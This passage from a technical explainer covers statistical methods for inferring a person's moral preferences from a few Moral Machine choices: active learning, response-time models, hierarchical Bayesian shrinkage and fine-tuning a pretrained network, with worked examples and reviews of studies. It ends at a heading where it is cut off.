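If the scenarios come in random order, there is a 51% chance that exactly one of the two Moral Machine scenarios about physical fitness is among the first eight. Suppose it sets one fit person against one unfit person with everything else equal, and no other training scenario varies fitness. Anna's weight for fitness then depends on a single click. If the search maximises the log-likelihood minus half the squared weight, clicking for the fit person gives a weight of +0.4, and clicking for the unfit person by mistake gives −0.4. After that mistake, the predicted probability that she saves the fit person in the next scenario of this kind is 40% instead of 60%.

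Without the penalty, the slip would change the prediction from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. If both fitness scenarios are in the training data, a slip in one cancels the answer to the other and leaves a weight of zero.

If all eight answers were about the same feature, one slip would be harmless. It would lower the unpenalised estimate from 100% to 88%, which is closer to Anna's true 92%. But a researcher who asks all eight questions about fitness learns nothing about age or lawbreaking.

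### Choosing the next scenario

Since some answers are worth more than others, a researcher can learn more from eight questions by choosing them well. Active learning is a way of choosing each question in the light of the answers so far:

1. Find the sets of weights that are still plausible given Anna's answers.
2. For each scenario that could come next, compute what each of these sets predicts.
3. Show Anna the scenario on which the predictions disagree most.
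4. Add her answer to the data and start again.

A common Bayesian version measures disagreement in bits, by subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose Anna's weights and her double's are equally plausible. Both sets make the same prediction for the three elderly jaywalkers, so that answer can't help tell them apart. For the three elderly people against three younger adults, the predictions are 35% and more than 99%, and the answer is worth 0.43 bit.

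A simpler version picks the scenario that is the closest choice under the current best model, meaning the one with U nearest to zero. This often works, but if every plausible model predicts 50%, the question is wasted, because Anna's answer is as uncertain as it could be and still doesn't favour one model over another. People also contradict themselves most on close choices.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested both versions against randomly chosen questions. They simulated people with random weights for three to 15 features, asked each of them up to 50 questions, and measured accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons. The learner always assumed a weighted sum. While the simulated people had stable weights and answered without noise, both versions beat random questions. The simulations then violated these assumptions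 in several ways:

| What the simulated person did | Bayesian version compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed weights once, with 5 features | Usually recovered and became more accurate again |
| Changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Decided by if-then rules instead of a weighted sum | No better or worse with few features, marginally better with many |
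| Used features that the learner didn't have | Advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Had fixed weights but added random noise to each comparison | More accurate even with strong noise |
| Drew slightly different weights for every question | No advantage in almost all cases |

After a person's weights change, active learning has a disadvantage that random questioning doesn't, because both its earlier questions and its new ones depend on answers that no longer describe the person. One simulated change, in which people narrowed their attention to their most important feature, resembles what the more stable participants did in the later kidney study.

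It is less clear which kind of noise real people show. Both kinds make close choices less stable, so the link between closeness and stability in the kidney studies doesn't show which one is present. The difference matters in practice because the Bayesian version kept its advantage under only one of them.

These simulations are more relevant to sets of 20 to 50 questions than to sets of eight, and they had no human participants. Keswani and colleagues also suggest that future work compare active learning with a stronger baseline, a fixed list of questions that were informative about earlier respondents. Such a list would be easier to use, and a person's early mistakes couldn't change which questions came next.

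### What response times can add

A website can also record how long Anna takes to click. Kim and colleagues studied response times for 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Moral Machine visitors from the United States, leaving out any over two minutes because visitors can walk away from the screen. They inferred each visitor's weights and used them to predict the visitor's choices. Visitors answered more slowly on average when the predicted probability was close to 50%. Kim and colleagues did not use the times to estimate the weights, but proposed doing so in future.

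In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer in all three controversial scenarios. In the scenario with the largest gap, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Haste therefore probably doesn't explain most changed answers. Part of the gap may come from comparing different people, since those who are nearly indifferent change their answers most and may be slow whichever patient they choose. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) also found the longest response times where its model predicted indifference, though it studied choices about altruism rather than moral dilemmas.

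The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, connects choices and times mathematically. It treats a decision as a running total that starts midway between two thresholds, one for each option. The total drifts towards one of them at a speed proportional to U, with random fluctuations on the way, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. With a suitable scale, the probability of each choice is exactly the logistic formula used so far. The average decision time, as a fraction of the time at U = 0, is

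T(U) / T(0) = tanh(U/2) / (U/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. In the scenario with the elderly jaywalkers, Anna's U was −2.3, so she should need 71% as long as someone who is indifferent. Ben's was −0.2, so he should need 99.7% as long.

The click therefore shows the sign of U, and the response time gives a clue to its size. This could help when a model fits all eight answers, because the clicks alone then favour ever larger weights, while a slow answer is evidence against very large ones.

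A single response time is weak evidence, however. In the kidney scenarios, response times typically had a standard deviation of about ten seconds, as large as their average. A researcher also has to estimate how cautious each person is and how fast they read. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016), which doesn't deal with moral choices, says the model's distribution of response times is difficult to work with and proposes a simpler one.

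A quick answer doesn't always mean a clear preference. In the 2025 kidney study, people whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster on average than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable. A model that used speed as a measure of conviction would be wrong about the first group.

In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to 6,500 Moral Machine decisions by 500 people. They let the drift depend on each person's weights for moral features and report that the model predicted both choices and response times. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), presents response times as one of three mechanisms that help a model infer a person's values from few judgements, along with describing characters by shared traits and learning from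 the group. Fitting the same model with and without response times and comparing its accuracy on held-out answers would show how much they contribute.

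## Using the group as an explicit prior: the hierarchical Bayesian model

A hierarchical Bayesian model includes the group prior explicitly in the formula for a person's weights. It treats Anna's weights as a random draw from a distribution that describes how weights vary within a group, and it estimates that distribution together with the weights of everyone in the group. A researcher can read this prior and change it, whereas in a pretrained network the group's influence is spread over thousands of parameters.

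### From the group to the person and back

The model has two steps. First, each person's weights come from a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(m, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights and m is the list of group means, one for each feature. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal contains the variances, which measure how much people's weights differ for each feature. The other entries are covariances, which show whether people with a high weight for one feature tend to have a high weight for another. In the second step, the logistic choice model gives the probability of each answer the person could give to a scenario.

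A researcher has only the answers and has to work backwards. Bayes' rule does this:

P(all weights, m, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | all weights) × P(all weights | m, Σ) × P(m) × P(Σ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A combination of individual weights and group distribution is more plausible if the weights fit the answers well, if they are typical of the group, and if the group distribution was plausible to begin with. Anna's answers affect the estimate of her weights and, through it, the estimate of the group. Everyone else's answers affect the group estimate in the same way, and the group estimate in turn affects the estimate of Anna's weights.

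The right-hand side is easy to compute for any combination, but no simple formula gives the best estimates. Researchers therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible combinations that visits plausible ones more often. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* used it to estimate how much weight each participant gave to total harm relative to a Rawlsian concern for whoever is worst off. It took 1,000 samples from each of four separate walks. The average of such samples is an estimate of the person's parameter, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

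Two simpler models are extreme cases of this one. If all the variances in Σ are zero, everyone has the same weights and the result is a group model (complete pooling). If the variances are very large, the group has no influence and each person's weights are estimated from their own judgements alone (no pooling). The hierarchical model estimates the variances and usually falls between the two. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) compared all three on a cognitive model unrelated to morality, with four parameters per person, and the hierarchical version had the lowest overall error.

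### One weight worked through

Take a single weight, the one for infants. Suppose the group mean is 1.0 and the variance between people is 0.5. Fitted on their own, Anna's answers give a weight of −0.2 with a sampling variance of 2.0, which measures how much this estimate would vary if she answered fresh sets of similar scenarios. The share of the final estimate that comes from her own data is

variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.2

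and the estimate starts at the group mean and moves that fraction of the way towards her own result:

1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.2 − 1.0) = 0.76

Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean "shrinkage". With four times as much data, the sampling variance falls to 0.5 and her share rises to 0.5. If her own result is still −0.2, the estimate is now 0.4.

| Anna's data | Sampling variance | Her share | Estimated weight | Probability of saving one infant, all else equal |
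|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Original amount | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Four times as much | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Sixteen times as much | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 51% |

The penalty on squared weights in the earlier sections is a special case of this. Subtracting half of each squared weight from the log-likelihood is the same as assuming a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty shrinks every weight towards 0, or indifference, while the group prior shrinks it towards what other people care about. The group also determines how strongly the weights are shrunk.

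These formulas assume that Anna's own result is normally distributed around her true weight, which is only an approximation when answers are yes or no. Two answers to scenarios in which the outcomes differ by one infant give a sampling variance of about 2.0. But they can't produce a result of −0.2, because Anna's own result is zero if she saves the infant once and infinite if she saves it twice or never.

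The full logistic model doesn't need a separate result for each person, so it handles these cases too. If Anna saves the infant in one of two judgements, the most probable weight under the same prior is 0.81, close to the approximation's 0.80. If she never saves it, the most probable weight is 0.40.

### Estimating the group from noisy people

The example took the group's mean and variance as known, but a researcher has to estimate them from the same few answers per person. The average of everyone's separate results is a reasonable estimate of the mean. The variance of those results overestimates the group's variance, because it includes noise as well as real differences between people. If the separate results have a variance of 2.5 and each has a sampling variance of 2.0, only the remaining 0.5 reflects real differences.

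Estimating a prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applies it to infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The samples differed in size, just as some visitors to a website answer more questions than others. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and its estimate shrank to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19%, which was then the highest of the 36.

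A fully Bayesian model like that of Kim and colleagues uses all plausible means and covariances rather than only the single best ones. This makes the estimates suitably uncertain when only a few people have answered.

### Why shrinkage lowers the average error

Pulling everyone's estimates towards those of other people reduces the total error, even if it may seem unfair to Anna. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that guarantees a lower expected total squared error when someone measures at least three quantities, each with independent normal noise of the same known variance. The rule pulls the measurements towards any fixed guess, by an amount computed from the data. The guarantee holds whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated.

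Efron and Morris used a version that pulls towards the average of the measurements and needs at least four of them. With k people and a noise variance of 1, it is

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3) / V) × (own result − average)

where V is the sum of the squared distances from the average. The fraction (k − 3) / V estimates how much of the spread is noise. If the results lie close together, V is small and the rule shrinks them strongly. If they are far apart, it hardly changes them, so a poor guess does little damage to the total.

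They tested the rule on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The rule gave each player's own record a share of 0.21, almost the same as Anna's. On a scale that equalises the noise, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter. He began the season at .400, and the rule predicted .290. He finished at .346, so his own record was slightly closer. Efron and Morris also tried a cautious version that limits how far any estimate can move from the player's own record. It predicted .351 for Clemente, but its total error across all the players was somewhat higher than the ordinary rule's.

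The infant example shows who gains and who loses. After shrinkage, the expected squared error in a person's weight is

0.2² × 2.0 + 0.8² × (true weight − 1.0)²

The first term is the remaining noise, which is only 0.08. The second is the error from pulling the person's estimate towards the group mean. The squared distance from the mean averages 0.5 across the group, so the expected error averages 0.40, compared with 2.0 without shrinkage.

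If Anna's true weight is −0.2, her expected error is 1.0. Shrinkage pulls her estimate towards a value she doesn't hold, but she is still better off with it because two answers are such unreliable evidence. For someone with a true weight of −2.0, the expected error is 5.8, nearly three times what it would be without the group. Shrinkage raises the expected error for anyone whose true weight is more than 1.73 from the group mean. That is about one person in 70 in a normally distributed group, but the proportion can be higher in a skewed group.

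All this assumes that the researcher knows the group distribution. If the researcher has to estimate its mean and variance from k people with the rule above, the average error is higher:

| People in the group | Average squared error in the weight |
|---|---|
| No group, own answers only | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.44 |
| Group distribution known exactly | 0.40 |

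The first few dozen people bring most of the benefit. Only more answers from Anna can bring the error below 0.40, however many other people respond. The last row corresponds to the simulation by Wiedeman and colleagues, in which the model received the exact mean and spread of the population.

### What the covariance adds

So far each weight has been treated separately. But Kim and colleagues expect people who value infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, because the two concepts are closely related. If the group's answers confirm this, a person's answer about infants is also evidence of how much that person values pregnancy.

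Suppose the group mean for pregnancy is 0.8, the variance is again 0.5, and the correlation between the two weights is 0.8. Anna's answers lowered her weight for infants by 0.24, from 1.0 to 0.76. Her weight for pregnancy then falls by 0.8 × 0.24, from 0.8 to 0.61, although she has never seen a scenario with a pregnant woman. With four times as much data on infants, her weight for pregnancy falls to 0.32.

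For the full list of weights, once the group distribution is known, the most probable values satisfy

w = m + Σ × [(y₁ − p₁)d₁ + (y₂ − p₂)d₂ + … + (yₙ − pₙ)dₙ]

Here yₜ is 1 if Anna swerved in scenario t and 0 if she stayed, pₜ is the probability of swerving according to the fitted weights, and dₜ is the list of differences between the outcomes. An answer that the fitted model finds likely contributes little to the sum, and an unlikely one contributes a lot. (The pₜ depend on w, so a computer has to search for the solution.)

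If a feature never differed between the outcomes in Anna's scenarios, its entry in the square brackets is zero. Without covariances, its weight stays exactly at the group mean. With covariances, multiplying by Σ spreads the effect of her answers to related features, including those her scenarios never varied.

It isn't always obvious which features go together. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, which describes the same model, suggests that someone who values infants highly may also value the elderly highly. That would make sense for a person who wants to protect the vulnerable, but a person who counts the years of life at stake would favour only the infants. The model estimates the sign and strength of each correlation from the group's answers, so the researcher doesn't have to decide them in advance.

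The covariance adds no information about Anna beyond what her answers and the group's contain. Suppose her answers had somehow revealed her exact sum of −2.3 in the earlier scenario with the three elderly jaywalkers. Her double has the same sum but a very different weight for elderly people. The group means below are invented, and the prior has equal variances and no covariances.

| | Elderly people | Children | Crossing on red |
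|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's true weights | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Her double's true weights | +2.0 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| Estimate with a penalty on large weights | −0.36 | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Group mean | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Estimate with the group prior | −0.14 | +0.85 | −0.34 |

The group prior gives an estimate much closer to Anna's preferences than the penalty does, but only because the invented group resembles her. Her double gets the same estimate, which is badly wrong for the double. A different Σ would divide the correction differently, with more going to the features on which people vary most, but Anna and her double would still share one estimate until they answered a scenario that separates age from lawbreaking.

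### The test on Moral Machine visitors

Kim and colleagues tried the model on 130,000 answers from 10,000 randomly selected visitors who had completed at least one session. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from this pool, with the usual eight training answers and five test answers from each person. They treated each sample as a single group, without sorting people by country or culture.

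They compared the hierarchical model with three benchmarks:

| Model | Whose weights? | What the weights describe | Link between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone | The original characters and factors | Everyone is the same |
| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone | The 18 shared features | Everyone is the same |
| Benchmark 3 | A set for each person | The 18 shared features | None |
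| Hierarchical model | A set for each person | The 18 shared features | Group mean and covariance |

The paper plots the accuracies as curves on a graph but doesn't give the numbers in the text. As the group grew, the hierarchical model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate. Benchmark 3 did not, because a person's neighbours have no effect on it.

According to Kim and colleagues, the gap between the curves for the first two benchmarks is the gain from describing characters by their shared features. The gap between benchmark 3 and the hierarchical model is the gain from the group, and the gap between benchmark 2 and the hierarchical model is the gain from giving each person their own weights. This last gap is the experiment's closest measure of an individual gain, because benchmark 2 is a group model that uses the same features and is tested on the same answers.

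Each of the last two gaps reflects two changes, though. The hierarchical model adds a group mean and a covariance matrix to benchmark 3, and individual weights and covariances to benchmark 2. A fifth model with individual weights and a group mean but no covariances would have shown how much the covariances contribute. The group mean alone could account for most of the advantage over benchmark 3.

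Small groups may also provide too little data to estimate such a detailed prior. With 18 features, the group distribution has 18 means, 18 variances and 153 correlations, 189 numbers in all. A group of four provides 32 training answers, and even a group of 128 provides only 1,024. In the smaller groups, the estimate of Σ must therefore depend heavily on the prior placed on it.

For an illustration with 99 Danish visitors, Kim and colleagues used the LKJ distribution as this prior, with a setting that mildly favours weak correlations. LKJ is a distribution over correlation matrices, in which every variance is 1. They don't explain how their model set the variances, which control how strongly each weight shrinks. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* explicitly builds the covariance matrix from a correlation matrix and a separate list of standard deviations.

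The test scenarios came from the same generator and the same sessions as the training scenarios. Because each theme comes up twice in a session, many test scenarios closely resembled one of the first eight. The experiment therefore shows how well the model predicts judgements about more dilemmas of the same kind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single source of data and suggest testing the model on moral dilemmas from other contexts.

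### Evidence from consumer research

Market researchers used hierarchical models to ask fewer questions long before the Moral Machine. In conjoint analysis, customers rate hypothetical products, and the researcher estimates how much each attribute matters to each customer. The traditional method, least squares, needs more ratings from each person than there are attributes, so the questionnaires are long.

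Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether group data could make up for an individual's missing ratings. Participants rated a full set of products, and the researchers then deleted some ratings at random. The hierarchical model recovered individual participants' weights even when so few ratings were left that least squares had no unique solution. A rating on a scale contains more information than a choice between two outcomes, so the model may estimate a person's weights less accurately from eight moral choices than from eight product ratings.

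Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between recruiting more people and asking each person more questions. If everyone rates the same products, the best design has more people and fewer questions per person when people differ a lot relative to the noise in their ratings. This design is meant for estimating the group distribution, and a researcher who wants to know about Anna in particular still has to ask her questions.

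A more recent comparison separates the effects of the mean and the covariance. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. It set aside 100 people from each as test users and fitted a hierarchical model to everyone else. Before a test user had made any choices, the group prior predicted their choices 11 to 50 percentage points more accurately than a prior centred on zero. None of that gain comes from learning about the individual, because at that point the model makes the same predictions for everyone who faces the same options. The group prior remained more accurate as test users made more choices, but by a smaller margin.

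The study also had a second prior, whose means came from a language model's guesses and whose covariance matrix had equal variances and no correlations. Arcanjo and colleagues replaced only this covariance matrix with the one from the hierarchical model. Before the first choice, the swap changed accuracy by at most two points. Afterwards, the model learned faster from each user's choices on six of the seven datasets. In four of them, it came within about a point of the full hierarchical model. The mean therefore matters most at the start, and the covariance determines how much the model learns from each answer. The swap changed both the correlations and the variances, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible for the faster learning.

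Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to much smaller groups. In a survey of Chinese car buyers, priors fitted to fewer than about six people were badly overconfident. Kim and colleagues' smallest group had four people, but they measured only accuracy, which doesn't penalise overconfidence.

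## Pretraining a network on the group, then fine-tuning it on one person

A hierarchical model's covariance matrix is manageable with 18 features, but the small kidney network from earlier has about 700 adjustable numbers and would need a matrix with some 245,000 different entries. Researchers who use networks therefore tend to bring in the group in a simpler way. They first train the network on many people's answers (pretraining), then continue training it on one person's answers (fine-tuning). The pretrained starting point and the short second stage have much the same effect as a prior, although nobody writes one down.

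### The procedure

1. Pool the group's answers, ignoring who gave them, and train a network on the pool. The result is a group model.
2. Make a copy of the network for Anna.
3. Work out how a small change in each of the copy's numbers would affect its error on Anna's answers, and change all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is one gradient step.
4. Repeat step 3 a few times, then stop.

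Before the first gradient step, Anna's copy makes the same predictions as the group model. After thousands of steps, it would probably reproduce all eight of her answers, including any she gave by mistake. The researcher wants something in between, and controls how far the copy moves from the group model mostly through the size and number of the steps.

### Why a few steps act as a prior

Take a single weight that starts at the group's value, and suppose that another value would fit Anna's own answers best. Close to that best value, her error curve is roughly a parabola:

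error = ½ × λ × (weight − best value)² + constant

The curvature λ measures how fast the error rises as the weight moves away from its best value. It is large if Anna's answers determine the weight well, and zero if they don't depend on it at all.

The slope of this curve is λ × (weight − best value), so a gradient step of size η covers a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance. After t steps, the weight has moved this fraction of the way from the group's value to Anna's best fit:

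1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

If ηλ is 0.05, five steps cover about 23% of the distance.

Suppose the researcher trains to the end but adds a penalty of ½ × α × (weight − group's value)² to the error. The weight then settles at a fraction λ / (λ + α) of the way from the group's value to the value that best fits the person's judgements. This is the hierarchical model's shrinkage formula, with λ as one over the sampling variance and α as one over the variance between people.

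In the infant example, the sampling variance was 2.0 and the variance between people was 0.5, so λ is 0.5 and α is 2. The penalty moves Anna's weight 20% of the way, from 1.0 to 0.76, as before. Five gradient steps of size 0.1 move it 23% of the way, to 0.73. Here the number of steps controls how far the weight moves, as the variance between people did under the penalty.

The two methods differ more as Anna gives more answers. In the table, each answer about an infant adds 0.25 to λ, which is the amount an answer adds when the choice is close.

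| Anna's answers about infants | λ | Moved by five steps | Moved with the penalty | Variance between people implied by five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 12% | 11% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 67% | 50% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 5 | 97% | 71% | 6.20 |

The last column uses a result from *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018). For linear regression, a fixed number of gradient steps gives exactly the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on the starting weights. The prior's covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. For a network, the final weights are still a compromise between the starting weights and the new data, but they needn't be the most probable weights under any prior that a researcher could write down.

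This prior depends on which questions Anna happens to get, which a real prior can't do. After 20 questions about infants, it implies differences between people over infants that are twelve times as large as those it implied before she answered anything.

The table is based on the sum of the errors over Anna's answers, but most software averages them by default. With averaging, λ doesn't grow with the number of answers, so five steps move the network about as far for someone with four answers as for someone with 64. The researcher then has to allow more steps for people who have answered more.

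The first row of the table matters most for short questionnaires. In a choice model with 18 features, eight answers leave ten or more directions undetermined. These directions have zero curvature, so fine-tuning leaves the weights along them at their group values. In a network, the directions that the answers affect are less cleanly separated from the rest, because scenarios share parameters. For example, an answer about a pregnant woman can also change the predictions for infants if the pretrained network uses the same units for both.

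### Stopping, penalising or freezing

Stopping early matters most when there are too few answers to determine the model's weights. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic models with more weights than answers, trained from weights of zero. If training never stops, the weights grow without limit, and so does the average penalty for confident mistakes on new answers. If it stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of answers grows. In a simulation with 2,000 weights and 1,000 answers, accuracy on new answers also fell once the model began to fit every training answer. But the right moment in the proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so a researcher has to find it by trial.

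Wu and colleagues also compared stopping after t steps with using a penalty of strength 1/(ηt), which is 2 in the infant example. If the error has no local minima above its lowest point, the two solutions lie at most 45 degrees apart, measured from the start, and their distances from the start differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415. Wu and colleagues start from zero, but the bounds also hold for a group start if we measure every weight from its pretrained value. The bounds don't carry over to a whole network, because its error can have such minima.

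For linear regression, *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that early stopping and a penalty give exactly the same result only if the penalty has a separate strength for each direction. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for a model that learns several tasks in a row, starting each from the weights learned on the last. Pretraining on the group and then fine-tuning on Anna is the two-task case.

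*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommends the explicit version of the penalty, called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". During fine-tuning, L2-SP pulls Anna's copy back towards the group, whereas the ordinary penalty on large weights pulls it away from the group and towards indifference.

Li and colleagues tested L2-SP by pretraining networks on large image collections and fine-tuning them on smaller ones. Accuracy at recognising dog breeds rose from 81.4% with the ordinary penalty to 85.1% with L2-SP, though both versions used early stopping. On a set of everyday objects, the gain was 2.0 points with 30 training photographs per category and 1.1 points with 60, so L2-SP helped more when data were scarcer. But even the smallest of these training sets had over 5,000 photographs, so we can't infer how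 large the gain would be with eight moral judgements. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than the ordinary penalty on images unlike those used in pretraining, so it may also do worse for people whose moral preferences are unlike the group's.

A researcher can also freeze most of the network and train only its last layer. In the kidney network, that layer combines 16 units, so Anna's copy would have 17 adjustable numbers instead of about 700. Fitting them is the same as fitting a choice model with the 16 units as its features, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Seventeen numbers are still too many for eight answers, so the researcher still needs to stop early or add a penalty.

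Freezing also limits what Anna's model can express. If a combination of features made no difference to the pooled answers, perhaps none of the 16 units responds to it, in which case reweighting the last layer can't make her model respond to it either. In the photograph experiments, freezing some layers improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but L2-SP with nothing frozen did better than any of these variants.

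*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) uses a related design for a different kind of judgement, namely which moral values a reader sees in a text. It adds a layer for each reader to a pretrained language model. The resulting model predicted individual readers' labels 10.2% more accurately on average than BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with ordinary fine-tuning.

### A centre without a spread

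Plain pretraining gives fine-tuning a starting point but doesn't estimate how much people differ from it. For example, everybody in one group might save the infant 73% of the time, while in another group 73% of people always save it and the rest never do. The pooled answers look the same, so pretraining produces the same network for both. In the first group, Anna's answer shows nothing about how she differs from the others, so fine-tuning should not move the model. In the second, one answer shows whether she always or never saves the infant, so fine-tuning should move the model to predicting that answer every time.

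The pretrained network's predictions are also closer to 50% than a typical person's choice probabilities. In the earlier group, the weight on infants had a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5. If one outcome saves three more infants than the other, someone with the mean weight chooses it with a probability of 95%. The average probability over the group is only 86%, because a few people care much less about infants, and a network trained on pooled answers learns to predict that average. If Anna is typical, the first few gradient steps may only move the network's probabilities further from 50%, which makes them more accurate without changing which outcome it predicts she will choose.

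To choose the number of steps, a researcher can fine-tune a separate copy of the network on eight answers from each of several hundred people, find the number of steps at which the copies best predict those people's remaining answers, and use that number for Anna. This amounts to estimating one overall spread instead of a whole covariance matrix.

A pretrained network connects some features that have similar effects on the pooled answers, as in the example of pregnant women and infants. Those connections don't show whether someone who values infants unusually highly also tends to value pregnancy unusually highly. Meta-learning is meant to capture such patterns by training the network to adapt to individuals from the start.

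### The experiment with simulated visitors

In their 2020 simulation, Wiedeman and colleagues tried the full procedure on Moral Machine scenarios. They created six populations of 3,000 simulated visitors each and kept 1,000 from each population for testing. In one population, the 18 weights followed a normal distribution. The other five had increasingly skewed weights, with most visitors close together and a few in a long tail.

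Every visitor answered 13 random scenarios, eight for training and five for testing. Each outcome involved up to five characters. In at least three quarters of the scenarios, both outcomes had the same number of characters, so that head count wouldn't decide every answer. Each answer was drawn at random, with its probability given by the logistic formula.

The network received 24 numbers describing a scenario and predicted the answer. Wiedeman and colleagues trained it on groups of 25, 50, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 visitors, which gave between 200 and 16,000 pooled answers. Larger groups generally made it more accurate. They then briefly fine-tuned it on eight answers from one person, found no significant improvement, and dropped this step. All their published results for the network therefore come from versions trained only on groups. The paper shows the accuracies only as graphs.

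The network beat the hierarchical model when the population was skewed, even though the hierarchical model used each visitor's own eight answers and received the population's true mean and covariance.

The shape of the skewed populations probably explains much of it. Wiedeman and colleagues set the skew of each weight with a number κ, which is zero for a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, the middle half of people fall within a band 1.35 standard deviations wide. At a κ of 2, that band is only 0.07 standard deviations wide, and the mean lies outside it. A few extreme people produce nearly all the variance. The hierarchical model assumes a normal distribution, so it greatly overestimates how much ordinary visitors differ from each other. It therefore shrinks their weights too little, and towards a mean that is not typical. The network doesn't assume a normal distribution and learns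 what most people choose.

The hierarchical model may have had a second disadvantage. Wiedeman and colleagues write that their method of producing skew preserves the covariance, but it preserves only the means and variances. For example, if two weights have a correlation of 0.5 and both are given a κ of 2, their correlation falls to 0.12. If the hierarchical model kept the original covariance matrix, its correlations were wrong in the same populations where it lost.

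### Why fine-tuning made no difference

Wiedeman and colleagues concluded that eight personal answers were too few to help the network. Their other models don't settle this, because the hierarchical model's lead over maximum likelihood shows only how much the group data helps when a person has given eight answers. To measure what those answers add to the group data, they would also have had to run the hierarchical model without them.

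Theory partly fills this gap for the normally distributed population. If a learner has the correct prior, using more answers can't lower its expected accuracy, and will raise it if the answers ever change its predictions. So the eight answers had some value, but it may have been small.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose the sum U varies from one scenario to the next according to a normal distribution around zero, and a model knows the source of a share r of its variance. Without slips, the model then favours the same outcome as the person in this share of the scenarios:

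1 − arccos(√r) / 180°

Suppose 80% of the variance comes from preferences that everyone shares and 20% from differences between people. A perfect group model would agree with the person 85% of the time. If a perfect learner recovers a quarter of the personal variance from the eight answers, r, the share of variance captured, rises from 80% to 85%. Agreement then rises by two percentage points, to 87%, and slips would reduce that gain.

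The gain is smaller when people are more alike. If differences between people make up only 5% of the variance, the same calculation gives a gain of one point. The strongly skewed populations are probably closer to this case, since nearly everyone in them has much the same weights. Wiedeman and colleagues expected personal answers to matter more in more varied groups, but they gave all six populations the same variances, so they couldn't test that idea directly.

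The fine-tuning may also have been too weak. The paper calls it brief, but gives neither the number of steps nor their size. If ηλ was 0.005 instead of 0.05, five steps would have moved the model only 2.5% of the way towards the person's own best fit, which would hardly change any prediction. Too many steps would probably have made the predictions worse, and the paper reports no such drop in accuracy.

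Batch normalisation, which this network used, may also have been a problem. During training, it rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance over the current batch of answers. Eight answers give very noisy estimates of both. Unless the researchers kept the group's mean and variance during fine-tuning, this noise could have cancelled a small improvement.

In chess, earlier attempts to adapt a group model to individual players needed 5,000 games per player, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang et al., 2026) reports a method that needs only 20. This shows that when fine-tuning fails, the reason may be the method more than the amount of data. Twenty games still contain several hundred moves, though, so the result isn't evidence that eight answers are enough.

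The test could probably have detected a gain of two percentage points in accuracy, but it could easily have missed a gain of half a point. Each population had 5,000 test answers, five from each of 1,000 test visitors. If fine-tuning changed the favoured outcome in one case out of ten, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.45 points.

I don't rule out any of the four explanations, but the most plausible combination is that little improvement was possible and brief fine-tuning achieved only a small part of it.

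### Real people

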